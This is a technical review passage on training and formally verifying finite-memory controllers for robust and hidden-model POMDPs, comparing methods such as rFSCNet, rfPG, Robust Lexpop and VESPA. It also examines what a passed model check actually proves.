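Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, adapted the loop to interval models. Carr is one of the authors, and the conference version appeared as *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2025). Their framework alternates between computing a controller for one ordinary POMDP from the set and finding a POMDP in the set on which that controller does badly. Their implementation, rFSCNet, trains a policy network in the first half. One round goes as follows:

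1. Compute a supervision policy for the current POMDP. In the first round, this POMDP uses the midpoints of the intervals.
2. Run the supervision policy in 256 simulations of up to 200 steps and record its choices after each history.
3. Train the policy network further to imitate those choices.
4. Extract a controller, for instance by grouping the network's hidden states with the clustering algorithm k-means++ and turning each cluster into a memory node.
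5. Compute the controller's robust value.
6. Select a new POMDP that is bad for this controller.

rFSCNet runs for up to 50 rounds and keeps the best controller it finds.

The supervision policy is the QMDP heuristic, which acts on the belief rather than the true state. For a fixed model, the history determines the belief, so a network that sees only the history can in principle copy every choice. But QMDP still gives little incentive to gather information. Galesloot and colleagues also tried the fast informed bound, an approximation that takes the next observation into account, and saw no major difference.

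For the robust value, a model checker solves equations like those of an ordinary induced Markov chain, except that each one uses the worst distribution the intervals allow. With $C(s,n)$ for the expected cost of the next step,

$$V(s,n) = C(s,n) + \max_{P}\sum_{s',n'} P(s',n' \mid s,n)\, V(s',n').$$

Suppose a move leads to a state with remaining cost 10 with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise to a state with remaining cost 2. The worst-case expected remaining cost after the move is $0.4 \cdot 10 + 0.6 \cdot 2 = 5.2$.

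This calculation can overstate the cost because it picks the worst distribution separately for each memory node. Suppose the robot crosses the same slippery cell twice with the same action, first in node 0 and then in node 1. Slipping costs 10 on the first crossing, and not slipping costs 10 on the second. With any fixed slip probability $x$, the expected cost is $10x + 10(1-x) = 10$. The robust evaluation uses $x = 0.4$ in node 0 and $x = 0.1$ in node 1, which gives $4 + 9 = 13$. Galesloot and colleagues prove that the result is always an upper bound on the cost.

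The error arises because the induced chain allows a different slip probability for each pair of state and memory node, whereas a real model has one slip probability for the cell. Allowing the probabilities to change over time does not cause the error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof, for discounted rewards, that under this kind of independence a fixed set of probabilities already attains the worst case over changing ones.

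The next training round needs a real model, so step 6 solves a linear program that picks one distribution for each state and action:

$$\max_{T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\; \sum_{n}\sum_{s'} \alpha(a \mid n, O(s))\; T(s' \mid s,a)\; V(s', n'), \qquad n' = \delta(n, O(s)).$$

The sum runs over all memory nodes, regardless of how often the controller is in each one when it reaches $s$. The selected model may therefore not be the worst one, and Galesloot and colleagues call the step a heuristic. The model may also not be a counterexample at all. If the cost in the slippery-cell example had to stay below 12, the check would fail because its bound is 13, although the controller's cost is 10 on every model in the set.

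### What worst-case training achieved on interval models

Galesloot and colleagues used four benchmarks, which range from about 4,300 to 13,600 states. In Aircraft, a plane has to avoid an intruder, and the pilot's responsiveness and the chance that the intruder changes direction each lie in the interval [0.6, 0.8]. The other three are grids where a move carries the agent several cells instead of one with a probability in [0.1, 0.4]. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must stay clear of adversaries, and in Intercept, it has to catch a robot before it leaves. Each action has a cost of 1, and a crash or other bad outcome adds another 100.

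The table shows robust costs, so lower is better. The values are medians over 20 runs, except in the first and third rows. The bottom two rows use the quantized bottleneck for extraction and differ in whether training moves to the worst-case models or stays on the midpoint model.

| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (agent sees the state) | 94.24 | 18.05 | 31.19 | 16.99 |
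| rFSCNet, k-means++ | 103.30 | 18.51 | 37.61 | 56.20 |
| rFSCNet, k-means++, best run | 102.03 | 18.16 | 36.65 | 34.95 |
| rFSCNet, quantized | 102.95 | 20.19 | 37.96 | 79.71 |
| Midpoint model only, quantized | 105.91 | 18.83 | 36.64 | 110.47 |

With the same extraction method, worst-case training lowered the cost by 28% on Intercept and 3% on Aircraft, but raised it by 7% on Avoid and 4% on Evade. On Intercept, changing the extraction method from quantization to k-means++ lowered the cost by another 23.5, not much less than the 30.8 from worst-case training. The extraction method also affects worst-case training, because the search finds the worst model for the extracted controller. If extraction distorts the network's behavior, the network then trains on a model that exposes the distortion rather than the network's own weakness.

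Galesloot and colleagues also compared rFSCNet with training on a fixed random model, on the lower or upper ends of the intervals, and on a new random model in each round. rFSCNet did clearly better than all of these on Aircraft and Intercept. On Avoid, training on the upper ends did slightly better than rFSCNet, while the others did very badly. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the upper ends are close to the worst case there. Training on one well-chosen model can be enough, but the engineer would have to know in advance which one.

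An earlier solver, based on sequential convex programming, optimises a controller whose size the user fixes beforehand. With three nodes, its controller had a cost of 116.03 on Aircraft and 37.97 on Evade, and it beat rFSCNet's median on Intercept. With nine nodes, it was worse than rFSCNet on all four benchmarks, perhaps because the extra variables make it easier to get stuck in a poor solution. On Aircraft, the solver took 1,134 seconds with three nodes, while rFSCNet took about 10,600 in its slowest configuration. rFSCNet spent most of its time on robust evaluation.

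### Improving the controller without a network

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) introduced rfPG, which adjusts a controller's action and memory probabilities directly, without a policy network or extraction. In each round, it finds the worst model for the current controller and takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller on that model. The gradients are exact because they come from the linear equations of the induced Markov chain.

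A step that helps on one model can lower the robust value, as in the two-model example, so rfPG returns the best controller from all rounds. It also uses momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones, and doesn't reset it when the worst model changes, so recent worst cases still influence the controller for a while.

Finding the worst model is difficult because a hidden-model POMDP can contain more than 100,000 models. Many differ in only a few transitions, so rfPG merges the transitions they share into one compact model, which offers a choice between variants where the models differ. Fixing the controller leaves an MDP whose only choices are between these variants. The synthesis tool PAYNT searches this MDP for the worst combination of choices that is consistent, meaning that it corresponds to a single model. If the choices may instead change from step to step, the minimum value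 for a group of models is a lower bound for every model in the group. The search can therefore discard the whole group if this bound is no lower than the value of the worst model found so far.

In a small example by Galesloot and colleagues, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. A controller optimised for one placement hits the obstacle at least once on average in another. rfPG's two-node controller uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in every placement.

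A larger experiment compares worst-case training with training on the average. Galesloot and colleagues drew ten models from a set of 12,000 grids with five obstacles each and trained a controller by ordinary gradient ascent on its average value over the ten. Its mean value was about −119 and its worst was −173. The controller that rfPG trained on the same ten models had a lower mean, about −133, but a better worst value, −149. On the full set, the worst value was −230 for the controller trained on the average and −220 for the rfPG controller. When rfPG could draw on all 12,000 models during training, its controller's worst value was −206.

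### Robust Lexpop and its buffer

Robust Lexpop, the version of Lexpop for hidden-model POMDPs, returns to training a policy network and adds a buffer, a growing collection of models to train on. Its main function does the following:

1. Start with a randomly initialised network and put a few random models in the buffer. Hudák and colleagues use six, or eleven for the benchmark avoid-large.
2. Train the network on the models in the buffer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.
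3. Extract a controller with Alergia or SIG.
4. Use PAYNT to find the controller's robust value and the model on which it does worst.
5. Add this model to the buffer.
6. Return to step 2 until time runs out, then output the controller and its robust value.

As written, the function returns the latest controller, which may not be the best one. The network and the SIG network carry over from round to round, while Alergia starts afresh each time.

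The buffer does not give its models equal weight. Training runs $S = 256$ simulators in parallel, and each model gets $q = 0.4$ times as many as the model added after it. For the shares to add up to $S$, the newest of $L$ models must get

$$a_L = \frac{S(1-q)}{1-q^{L}}$$

simulators. The formula in the paper has $S$ and $L$ the wrong way round, which would give the newest of seven models only about four simulators. With the corrected formula, seven models get about 154, 62, 25, 10, 4, 2 and 1. The newest always has at least 60% of the simulators, and a model added more than six rounds before it is entitled to less than one. The buffer thus stores every worst case, but training effectively uses only the last few. Hudák and colleagues compare this to momentum.

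In the two-model example, these weights would not stop the flipping. If the newest model has weight $w \ge 0.6$ and $p$ is the probability of the action it favors, the weighted average is $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 1$, so a policy trained to the optimum would still switch sides every round. Short rounds can prevent this in practice by ending before the policy reaches the optimum. After an initial phase, each round has only 25 to 150 training iterations, depending on the benchmark. Hudák and colleagues note that longer rounds risk over-optimising for specific models.

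### Robust Lexpop against rfPG

Hudák and colleagues gave both methods one hour and ran each ten times. The table shows the average robust value over the middle half of the runs, and higher is better. The values for drone-2-6-1 are success probabilities, and the others are expected rewards.

| Benchmark | Most states in one model | Models | rfPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
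| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

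rfPG does better on the two benchmarks with the smallest models, where it can afford many exact gradient steps and loses nothing in extraction. Lexpop does better on the larger ones, although on avoid only the Alergia version has a statistically significant lead, and a narrow one ($p = 0.04$).

On drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, where the gaps are very large, Hudák and colleagues had to cut rfPG's controllers to one node because it couldn't finish its first round with more. rfPG therefore had no memory on these benchmarks. The results show that exact gradients take too much computation at this size, but not how well rfPG's way of using worst-case models would work with the same memory as Lexpop. The result on avoid-large is more informative, because rfPG kept its normal controller size there and still did clearly worse on average. Its best run there, however, reached −166.14, which is better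 than Lexpop's average.

### Worst-case models or random ones

To test whether searching for the worst model is worthwhile, Hudák and colleagues repeated the training on drone-2-6-1 with randomly chosen models. Training became unstable, and the controllers' robust values were considerably lower with both extraction methods. The gap between the network and the controller also became very large. Part of this gap would arise even with perfect extraction, because they measured the network on the models in the buffer, which are mostly typical under random selection, and the controller on its worst model out of all 3,200. The drop in the controllers' robust values is better evidence that the search helps, since those values measure the same quantity under both kinds of selection.

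Galesloot and colleagues had run the same test on rfPG, which has no extraction step to complicate the comparison. On their network benchmark, with 140 models, random selection did almost as well as worst-case selection. On a power-management benchmark with about 131,000 models, random selection did much worse and its results fluctuated widely.

This difference depends on how rare the difficult models are, not just on the total number of models. If 14 out of 140 models are difficult, 20 random draws have about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 5 out of 3,200 are difficult, the chance is about 3%, so the network will probably never train on a model that determines its robust value.

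## Evidence on whether the feedback helps

Comparing worst-case models with random ones tests one kind of feedback, the choice of which model to train on next. The original loop for a single POMDP uses critical states as feedback, and the 2019 and 2021 experiments include no comparable test of these.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2021

Carr and colleagues used the same two groups of benchmarks in 2019 and 2021. The first group consists of square gridworlds with temporal-logic tasks, where the agent can move in four directions and sees only nearby obstacles. In Navigation(4), for example, it has to cross a four-by-four grid without hitting a moving obstacle or any of the fixed ones. The second group consists of standard POMDPs: mazes, grids where the agent can't see its position, and RockSample.

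The experiments compared the loop with PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, which the paper's tables list as pomdpSolve. SolvePOMDP is a point-based solver, which computes values for a selection of beliefs instead of all of them. Every method had 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds. The loop ran for its usual ten rounds.

The table gives success probabilities for Navigation, the expected number of steps for Maze and Grid, and the expected reward for RockSample. Where both solvers produced a result, the solver column shows the better one. The 2019 results for Navigation come from controllers without memory.

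| Task | States | Solver | 2019 loop | 2021 loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(3) | 333 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Navigation(4) | 1,088 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Navigation(5) | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Navigation(10) | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Navigation(30) | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Maze(5), steps | 23 | 12.04 | 14.40 | 13.29 |
| Grid(5), steps | 25 | 5.42 | 6.62 | 5.91 |
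| RockSample[7,8], reward | 12,545 | 21.46 | 20.32 | 19.53 |

On Navigation(4), the 2021 loop came within 0.01 of PRISM-POMDP's 0.93 and took 160 seconds instead of 1,035. However, 0.93 is a lower bound, so the best possible value may be higher. The same is true of the 21.46 on RockSample[7,8], where the loop earned 9% less reward in about a tenth of the time. At least part of that shortfall comes from the full-information teacher, which never checks a rock.

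Carr and colleagues say the 2021 controllers for the temporal-logic tasks are within 2% of the optimum. PRISM-POMDP produced a result for six of these tasks, and the claim holds for three of the six. The largest gap, 11%, is on the smallest slippery delivery grid.

Results on the large grids are harder to judge because no solver provided a reference value. The loop did better on the thirty-by-thirty grid than on the ten-by-ten grid that supplied its training data, probably because a single moving obstacle is easier to avoid when there is more space. A success probability of 0.97 may therefore be excellent or mediocre for the larger grid. The results don't include the full-information teacher's success probability, which would have given an upper limit, at least for the grids where Storm computed a teacher.

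In 2021, these experiments showed that the loop could return verified controllers for models about a thousand times larger than PRISM-POMDP could handle. They provide little evidence of how the loop compares with current solvers. The solver that Hudák and colleagues used as their baseline in 2026 returns a policy for a model with 520,000 states.

### Ten rounds of improvement

The main evidence that the feedback helps comes from plots of results from each round of the loop. Carr and colleagues plotted these for navigation on a six-by-six grid in 2019, and added Navigation(5), slippery delivery on a five-by-five grid and a small RockSample problem in 2021. In each case, the number of critical states falls while the success probability or reward rises. The improvement levels off after about eight rounds.

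The falling number of critical states adds little evidence beyond the rising success probability, because both are calculated from the same solved equations. If a controller improves for any reason, fewer states will usually count as critical.

The feedback at least takes little time on a small model. On Navigation(5), training took 66% of the time and verification only 0.7%. The whole diagnosis, including the search for critical pairs and the entropy test, took about 3%, so a modest benefit would justify it. Diagnosis takes a larger share of the time on large models.

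### The missing control

By the tenth round, the network has trained for longer and on more data than in the first. The new runs start in critical states, and the linear program changes the actions in them. The controller may also gain memory nodes. The curves show the combined effect of these changes, so they can't show how much the counterexamples contributed.

More data alone could explain a large part of the improvement. The initial network for Navigation(5) trained on about 4,500 samples, and in the entropy experiment on the same grid, the training data grew to the order of 100,000. A network trained on so little data would probably improve with twenty times as much, wherever the new runs began.

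Choosing the best of ten controllers also raises the result, because extraction is partly random. Suppose ten controllers extracted from an unchanged network had success probabilities that varied roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten would on average be about 0.03 above the mean, without any learning.

The 2019 results suggest that variation of this size is realistic. On Navigation(10), the controller with four handwritten memory nodes reached 0.85 and the one with eight reached 0.81. Extra memory should not reduce the best achievable value, so the drop must come from training, either by chance or because a larger controller needs more data. The 2021 paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so readers can't tell which of its smaller differences would replicate.

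A suitable control would start with the same network, run for the same ten rounds, and add the same number of new training sequences in each round, but those sequences would start in the ordinary initial states and follow the original teacher. A second control could start the sequences in the critical states but keep the teacher's original actions, which would separate the effect of the starting states from that of the linear program. The 2019 and 2021 experiments include neither control.

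The comparisons with other methods don't isolate the effect of the feedback. PRISM-POMDP differs from the loop in every respect, so comparing the two tests the whole procedure. The 2019 and 2021 versions both use counterexamples, so the differences between them mostly reflect how each builds the controller's memory.

### Lexpop without any feedback

For a single POMDP, Lexpop performs training, extraction and verification only once, so its results show how well these steps work without a loop. Hudák and colleagues compared it with SAYNT, a solver that combines partial belief exploration with a symbolic search for finite-state controllers. Lexpop trained each network for about 23 minutes and spent another 2 to 8 minutes on extraction, while SAYNT had 30 minutes.

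The table compares SAYNT's results with the earlier values for Lexpop's SIG controllers. SAYNT is deterministic and ran once. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are success probabilities.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.71 |
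| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Lexpop outperforms SAYNT on the five larger models. Hudák and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.001 for each, the value a one-sided sign test gives when all ten runs beat SAYNT. On the largest models, SAYNT relied mainly on a memoryless policy that it found at the start and could not improve within the time limit.

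On rocks-16, the cost of Lexpop's controller is about a third higher than that of SAYNT's. Most of the gap comes from the policy network, which did hardly better than the controller extracted from it. The network learned a worse policy than SAYNT found with full knowledge of the model. Rocks-16 would be a good test of the feedback, since a check could show where the controller loses value and training could concentrate on those situations.

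These results show that good controllers for large models don't require feedback from a model checker, but not that such feedback would be useless there. Reinforcement learning already provides its own feedback, because each new batch of data comes from the current policy and includes its mistakes. The imitation learning in the 2021 loop lacks this, because its first data set contains only the teacher's runs. Critical states may therefore add less to Lexpop than to the earlier method, except for failures that seldom occur in training.

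Hudák and colleagues couldn't run the 2021 method, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods. The published results can't substitute for one because the two groups used different baseline solvers, and even benchmarks with similar names are different models. For example, Carr and colleagues' Maze(10) has 38 states, while Lexpop's maze-10 has about 4,800.

### Training with and without counterexamples

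*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on policies without memory, using decision trees as the policies. A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. The agent sees the full state, so the test provides only indirect evidence about recurrent policies.

One of the tasks is CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right without leaving its track. To verify a tree, the method starts with a box that contains every start state. It splits the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, moves each piece forward one step and encloses the result in a new box. It repeats this for 200 steps or until a box touches the unsafe region. The boxes can be slightly larger than the set of reachable states, so a proof of safety is reliable but an apparent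 failure may be a false alarm.

When the check fails, the method traces the unsafe part of the box back by ten steps, to a point where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure. Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions, and the rest start in ordinary states to prevent forgetting. Each round trains the policy with PPO for 100,000 steps. The new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the old one.

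The control, called Uninformed, runs the same rounds with the same settings and random seeds, but all of its episodes start in ordinary states. The table shows the average number of steps proven safe and the average return, which is at most 500.

| Rounds | Safe steps, VESPA | Safe steps, Uninformed | Return, VESPA | Return, Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 496 | 496 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 459 | 487 |
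| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 445 | 473 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 429 | 468 |
| 10 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 423 | 477 |

With counterexamples, VESPA took two rounds to reach a level that the control, which had none, reached in ten. But by the end the control had gained 21.4 steps, about three quarters of VESPA's 28.9. Most of VESPA's improvement came from further training combined with a verifier that rejected worse trees, which VESPA's curve alone would not show. Part of the rise in Carr and colleagues' curves could have a similar explanation.

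The averages are lower bounds, because verification often ran out of memory before it found a failure. Running out of memory ended 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 Uninformed runs, so the final gap may be larger than it looks. The gains also vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 steps for both methods.

The comparison is clearer when runs are paired by starting policy and random seed. After three rounds, VESPA had the deeper proof in 26 of the 48 pairs and Uninformed in 5, while the rest were tied or impossible to rank. If the pairs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 experiments. VESPA's advantage is probably real even though the pairs aren't fully independent. All 48 come from 12 trained policies, each used in two equivalent forms and with two random seeds.

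However, the average return fell by 73 points with VESPA and by 19 with Uninformed. König and colleagues suggest that returns fell because training episodes end at step 200, while the return covers up to 500 steps. That mismatch applies to both methods, so it doesn't explain why VESPA's return fell further. The median stayed at 492, so a minority of policies became much worse. A similar loss could go unnoticed in the POMDP loop if the specification covers only safety.

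The second task, MountainCarContinuous, gave weaker evidence. A car has to build up momentum in a valley and reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. König and colleagues divided the range of start positions into 16,384 regions and verified the policies on each one. Initially, the policies provably reached the goal from 55.7% of the regions on average. After five rounds, the average was 99.6% with VESPA and 99.2% when training used no counterexamples.

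VESPA produced a policy proven to succeed from every start position in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for Uninformed. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs of runs, VESPA alone in 11, and Uninformed alone in 4. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. In the pairs where both succeeded, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds on average and Uninformed needed 2.7.

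The CartPole experiments also show why a verifier can provide training data that sampling would miss. One tree had a near-perfect average return, and only 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to a failure within 200 steps. A 1,000-episode test would have about a 0.01% chance of including any of them.

VESPA's training resembles Carr and colleagues' untested suggestion of starting reinforcement-learning episodes in critical states. But VESPA's decision trees can be trained from any state, while a recurrent policy also needs a history that matches the state. VESPA's results therefore can't show whether counterexamples would help a POMDP loop that starts episodes in critical states without a history.

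### How broadly to search for counterexamples

Another controlled test concerns safety certificates instead of policies. A certificate is a function $V$ that marks a region of states, those with $V(x) \le 0$, from which a fixed controller will stay safe forever. Every state in the region must be safe, and every step from inside the region must end inside it. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, trained neural networks to represent such functions. A counterexample here is a state in the network's region that is unsafe or from which the next step leaves the region.

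The method first labels sample states as violations or non-violations and trains a collection of randomized decision trees to predict the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the method draws new states from the boxes where the trees agree in predicting violations. It checks each new state exactly and trains the network only on confirmed violations. If no new violations turn up for a while, an exact solver checks the whole space and either certifies the network or returns another counterexample.

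To test whether the boxes help, Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform sampling from the whole state space. Both versions trained only on real violations, with the same settings and 5,000-iteration limit. The experiment therefore compares two ways of finding counterexamples. It can't show whether counterexamples are better than ordinary data, because neither version used any.

On Pendulum, which has two state variables, the version with boxes took an average of 1,563 iterations to obtain a verified certificate (standard deviation 111), while uniform sampling took 1,934 (standard deviation 506). Each average comes from only three runs, and the difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The result is much clearer on Robot Arm, which has six state variables. The version with boxes took 2,129 iterations (standard deviation 81), while uniform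 sampling produced no certificate within the limit.

The number of variables probably explains much of this contrast. If the violations lie in a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range, one uniform sample in 100 hits the region when there are two variables. With six, only one in a million does, so uniform sampling would find almost no counterexamples to train on.

A more common approach, projected gradient descent, starts from a state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes a violation more likely. On Pendulum, this took 2,014 iterations on average, no better than uniform sampling. On Robot Arm, it did find certificates, but they covered only 49% of the truly safe states, compared with 70% for the version with boxes. Clement and colleagues argue that this kind of search corrects isolated failures and leaves others nearby. On their version of CartPole, however, their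 box method certified a slightly smaller region than gradient search did (45.0% compared with 45.9%), because boxes fit the curved boundary of the unsafe region poorly.

The POMDP loop doesn't have this search problem, because the model checker finds all the critical pairs at once, so it would gain little from better search methods. It still has to choose which critical pairs to train on. Clement and colleagues' results are a reason to draw them from many parts of the model, so that retraining doesn't correct one failure and miss similar ones nearby.

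## What a passed check proves

For the agent that someone actually deploys, the soundness guarantee of Carr and colleagues rests on five premises:

1. The deployed agent is the checked controller.
2. The controller's rules cover every pair of memory node and observation that a run can reach.
3. The POMDP matches the real environment.
4. The specification expresses what the engineer wants.
5. The model checker's arithmetic is correct.

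### Gaps in the controller's table

Quantization leaves gaps in the memory update for combinations that never came up in the simulated runs. A combination that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 0.9 probability of never appearing in 1,000 simulated runs. The software that builds the induced Markov chain needs a rule for these gaps.

Suppose runs reach a gap with probability 0.02, and the software makes the agent stay there forever. If the requirement is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, this is harmless, because every run that reaches the gap counts as a failure and the true success probability can't be lower than the computed one. But if the requirement is to crash with probability at most 0.05, those runs count as not crashing, so the true crash probability could be 0.06 when the computed value is 0.04.

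Carr and colleagues don't describe how they handle gaps. A simple remedy is to choose a default for each gap, such as the most common next node, and use it in both the checked chain and the deployed controller. SIG controllers don't have these gaps.

### The right model and the right requirement

The proof applies to the POMDP, so it holds for the environment only if the POMDP models that environment accurately. Training and checking against a set of models relaxes this requirement, but the true model still has to be in the set. Carr and colleagues justify their gridworlds as a minimal safety check, arguing that a policy that is unsafe in such simple surroundings is unlikely to be safe in the real world. That is a good reason to reject a controller that fails the check, but it doesn't justify trusting one that passes.

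The specification can be wrong too. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out, it is ambiguous what it means for a system to behave "as desired", which is why engineers write formal specifications. But it is easy to make mistakes in a formula. In an example from their survey, a robot in an office building must never visit the conference room while it is occupied, and the formula for this is

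$$\Box\, C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C.$$

By the usual convention, the operator $\Box$ ("always") applies only to what comes directly after it, so the formula means that if the room is occupied forever, the robot isn't in it at the start. A robot that walks in on a meeting an hour later still satisfies the formula. The intended requirement needs brackets, as in $\Box\,(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$.

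A correctly written formula can omit a requirement. The navigation task requires the agent to avoid collisions only until it reaches the goal, so a controller that hits an obstacle just after reaching the goal still passes. The probability also applies to a single run. The controller for the thirty-by-thirty grid succeeds with probability 0.97, so it has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure.

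### When the checker stops too early

For large chains, model checkers often use value iteration to approximate the solution of the linear equations. They start with 1 for goal states and 0 for all other states, then repeatedly recompute each state's value from its successors' values. After $k$ rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the goal from that state within $k$ steps. The values therefore rise towards the true probabilities and never exceed them, apart from rounding errors.

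A common rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold, such as $10^{-6}$, but the values may still be far from the solution. Suppose a robot waits at a jammed door. At each step it stays there with probability $1 - 10^{-6}$, and otherwise it is equally likely to reach the goal or crash. Its true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1/2. The first round raises the value from 0 to $5 \cdot 10^{-7}$. This change is below the threshold, so the computation stops and returns almost 0.

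An error in this direction can only cause a false alarm when the requirement is to reach the goal with at least a given probability, but it can let a bad controller pass when the requirement limits the probability of crashing. The robot at the door crashes with probability 1/2, but the same computation would give almost 0. A bad controller can also pass a requirement to stay safe with at least a given probability, if the tool computes the probability of staying safe as 1 minus the probability of a crash.

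Interval iteration avoids the error by running a second computation from above, which starts at 1 for every pair that can reach the goal and stays at 0 for the rest. The true probability always lies between the two computed values, and both converge to it. The tool stops when the gap between them is smaller than the required precision. For the robot at the door, the gap after $k$ rounds is $(1-10^{-6})^k$, so it takes about 14 million rounds to fall below $10^{-6}$. Solving the equation directly gives 1/2 immediately, but direct methods can require too much computation for large chains.

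Carr and colleagues name the model checkers they used, PRISM and Storm, but not the solution method or the precision. Early stopping matters most when runs can last a very long time, so it probably had little effect on their short navigation tasks.

### Why the proof doesn't extend to the network

The title of the 2021 paper refers to verifiable RNN-based policies, and Carr and colleagues say they mainly aim to provide provable guarantees for such policies. But they say that the guarantees for the controller "do not directly carry over" to the network.

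*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies the method's guarantee as probabilistic and its scope as a single step. Neither label fits the check on the controller. The check covers whole runs, and it proves a statement about a probability rather than giving a statistical result, which would have some chance of being wrong.

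One can still bound how far the network's success probability lies from the controller's. After a history $h$, let $\mu_h$ be the network's distribution over actions and $\alpha_h$ the controller's, averaged over the nodes it might be in if its memory update is random. Their disagreement is

$$d(h) = \frac12 \sum_{a \in A} |\mu_h(a) - \alpha_h(a)|.$$

Imagine running the network and the controller side by side in the same model. As long as they have the same history, one can draw their actions jointly so that the actions match with probability $1 - d(h)$, without changing how often each agent takes each action. When the actions match, both runs move to the same next state. The runs are therefore identical until the first time the actions differ, and if that never happens, both succeed or both fail. The two success probabilities can differ by at most the probability that the runs separate.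 Over $T$ steps,

$$|p_{\text{network}} - p_{\text{controller}}| \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the runs separate}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[d(h_t)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the histories $h_t$ in the controller's runs.

If the disagreement is at most $\epsilon$ after every history, the two runs remain identical for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$, so the success probabilities differ by at most $1 - (1-\epsilon)^T$. With 1% disagreement at each of 100 steps, summing the disagreements gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. The tighter bound is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. If the controller has a verified success probability of 0.95, the network's could therefore be as low as 0.32.

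The gap can be this large. Suppose a corridor takes 100 steps to cross and a wrong action at any step is fatal. A controller that never makes a mistake succeeds with probability 1, while a network with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step succeeds with probability 0.37. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors compound. In practice the gap may be much smaller. In the Lexpop results given earlier, extraction changed success probabilities by at most 0.03.

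A useful guarantee requires very close agreement between the network and the extracted controller. With 0.01% disagreement at each of 100 steps, their success probabilities differ by at most 0.01. But proving that the disagreement is this small after every history would mean verifying the network itself. Simulated runs can estimate the average disagreement, but simulating the network and counting its successes would be more direct. For tasks with no time limit, such as patrolling forever, the bound is useless unless disagreements become rarer over time.

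The same reasoning applies to errors in the model, with $d$ measuring the difference between the real and the modelled transition probabilities. An error of 1% at each of 100 steps could also change the success probability by up to 0.63.

### Simulating the network instead

Simulation gives a statistical guarantee for the network directly. Let $\hat p$ be the proportion of successes in $n$ independent runs and $p$ the true success probability. Hoeffding's inequality states that

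$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

For 512 runs and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of about ±0.06. If 480 of the 512 runs succeed, the interval extends from about 0.88 to just under 1, so the result doesn't establish a success probability of at least 0.9.

Testing several networks widens the margin. If the loop runs for ten rounds and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 50%. For 95% confidence in all ten intervals at once, each can have only a 0.5% chance of missing, which increases the margin to about ±0.076. An exact check needs no such correction, so the loop can check a thousand controllers and keep the best one without making the result less certain.

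However, increasing the runs per network from 512 to 833 brings the margin for ten networks back to ±0.06. Even for 10,000 networks, about 1,800 runs each would be enough.

High precision and rare failures require many more runs. A margin of ±0.001 for a single network takes about 1.8 million runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The computation needed for an exact check depends mainly on the size of the chain, not on how rare the failures are.

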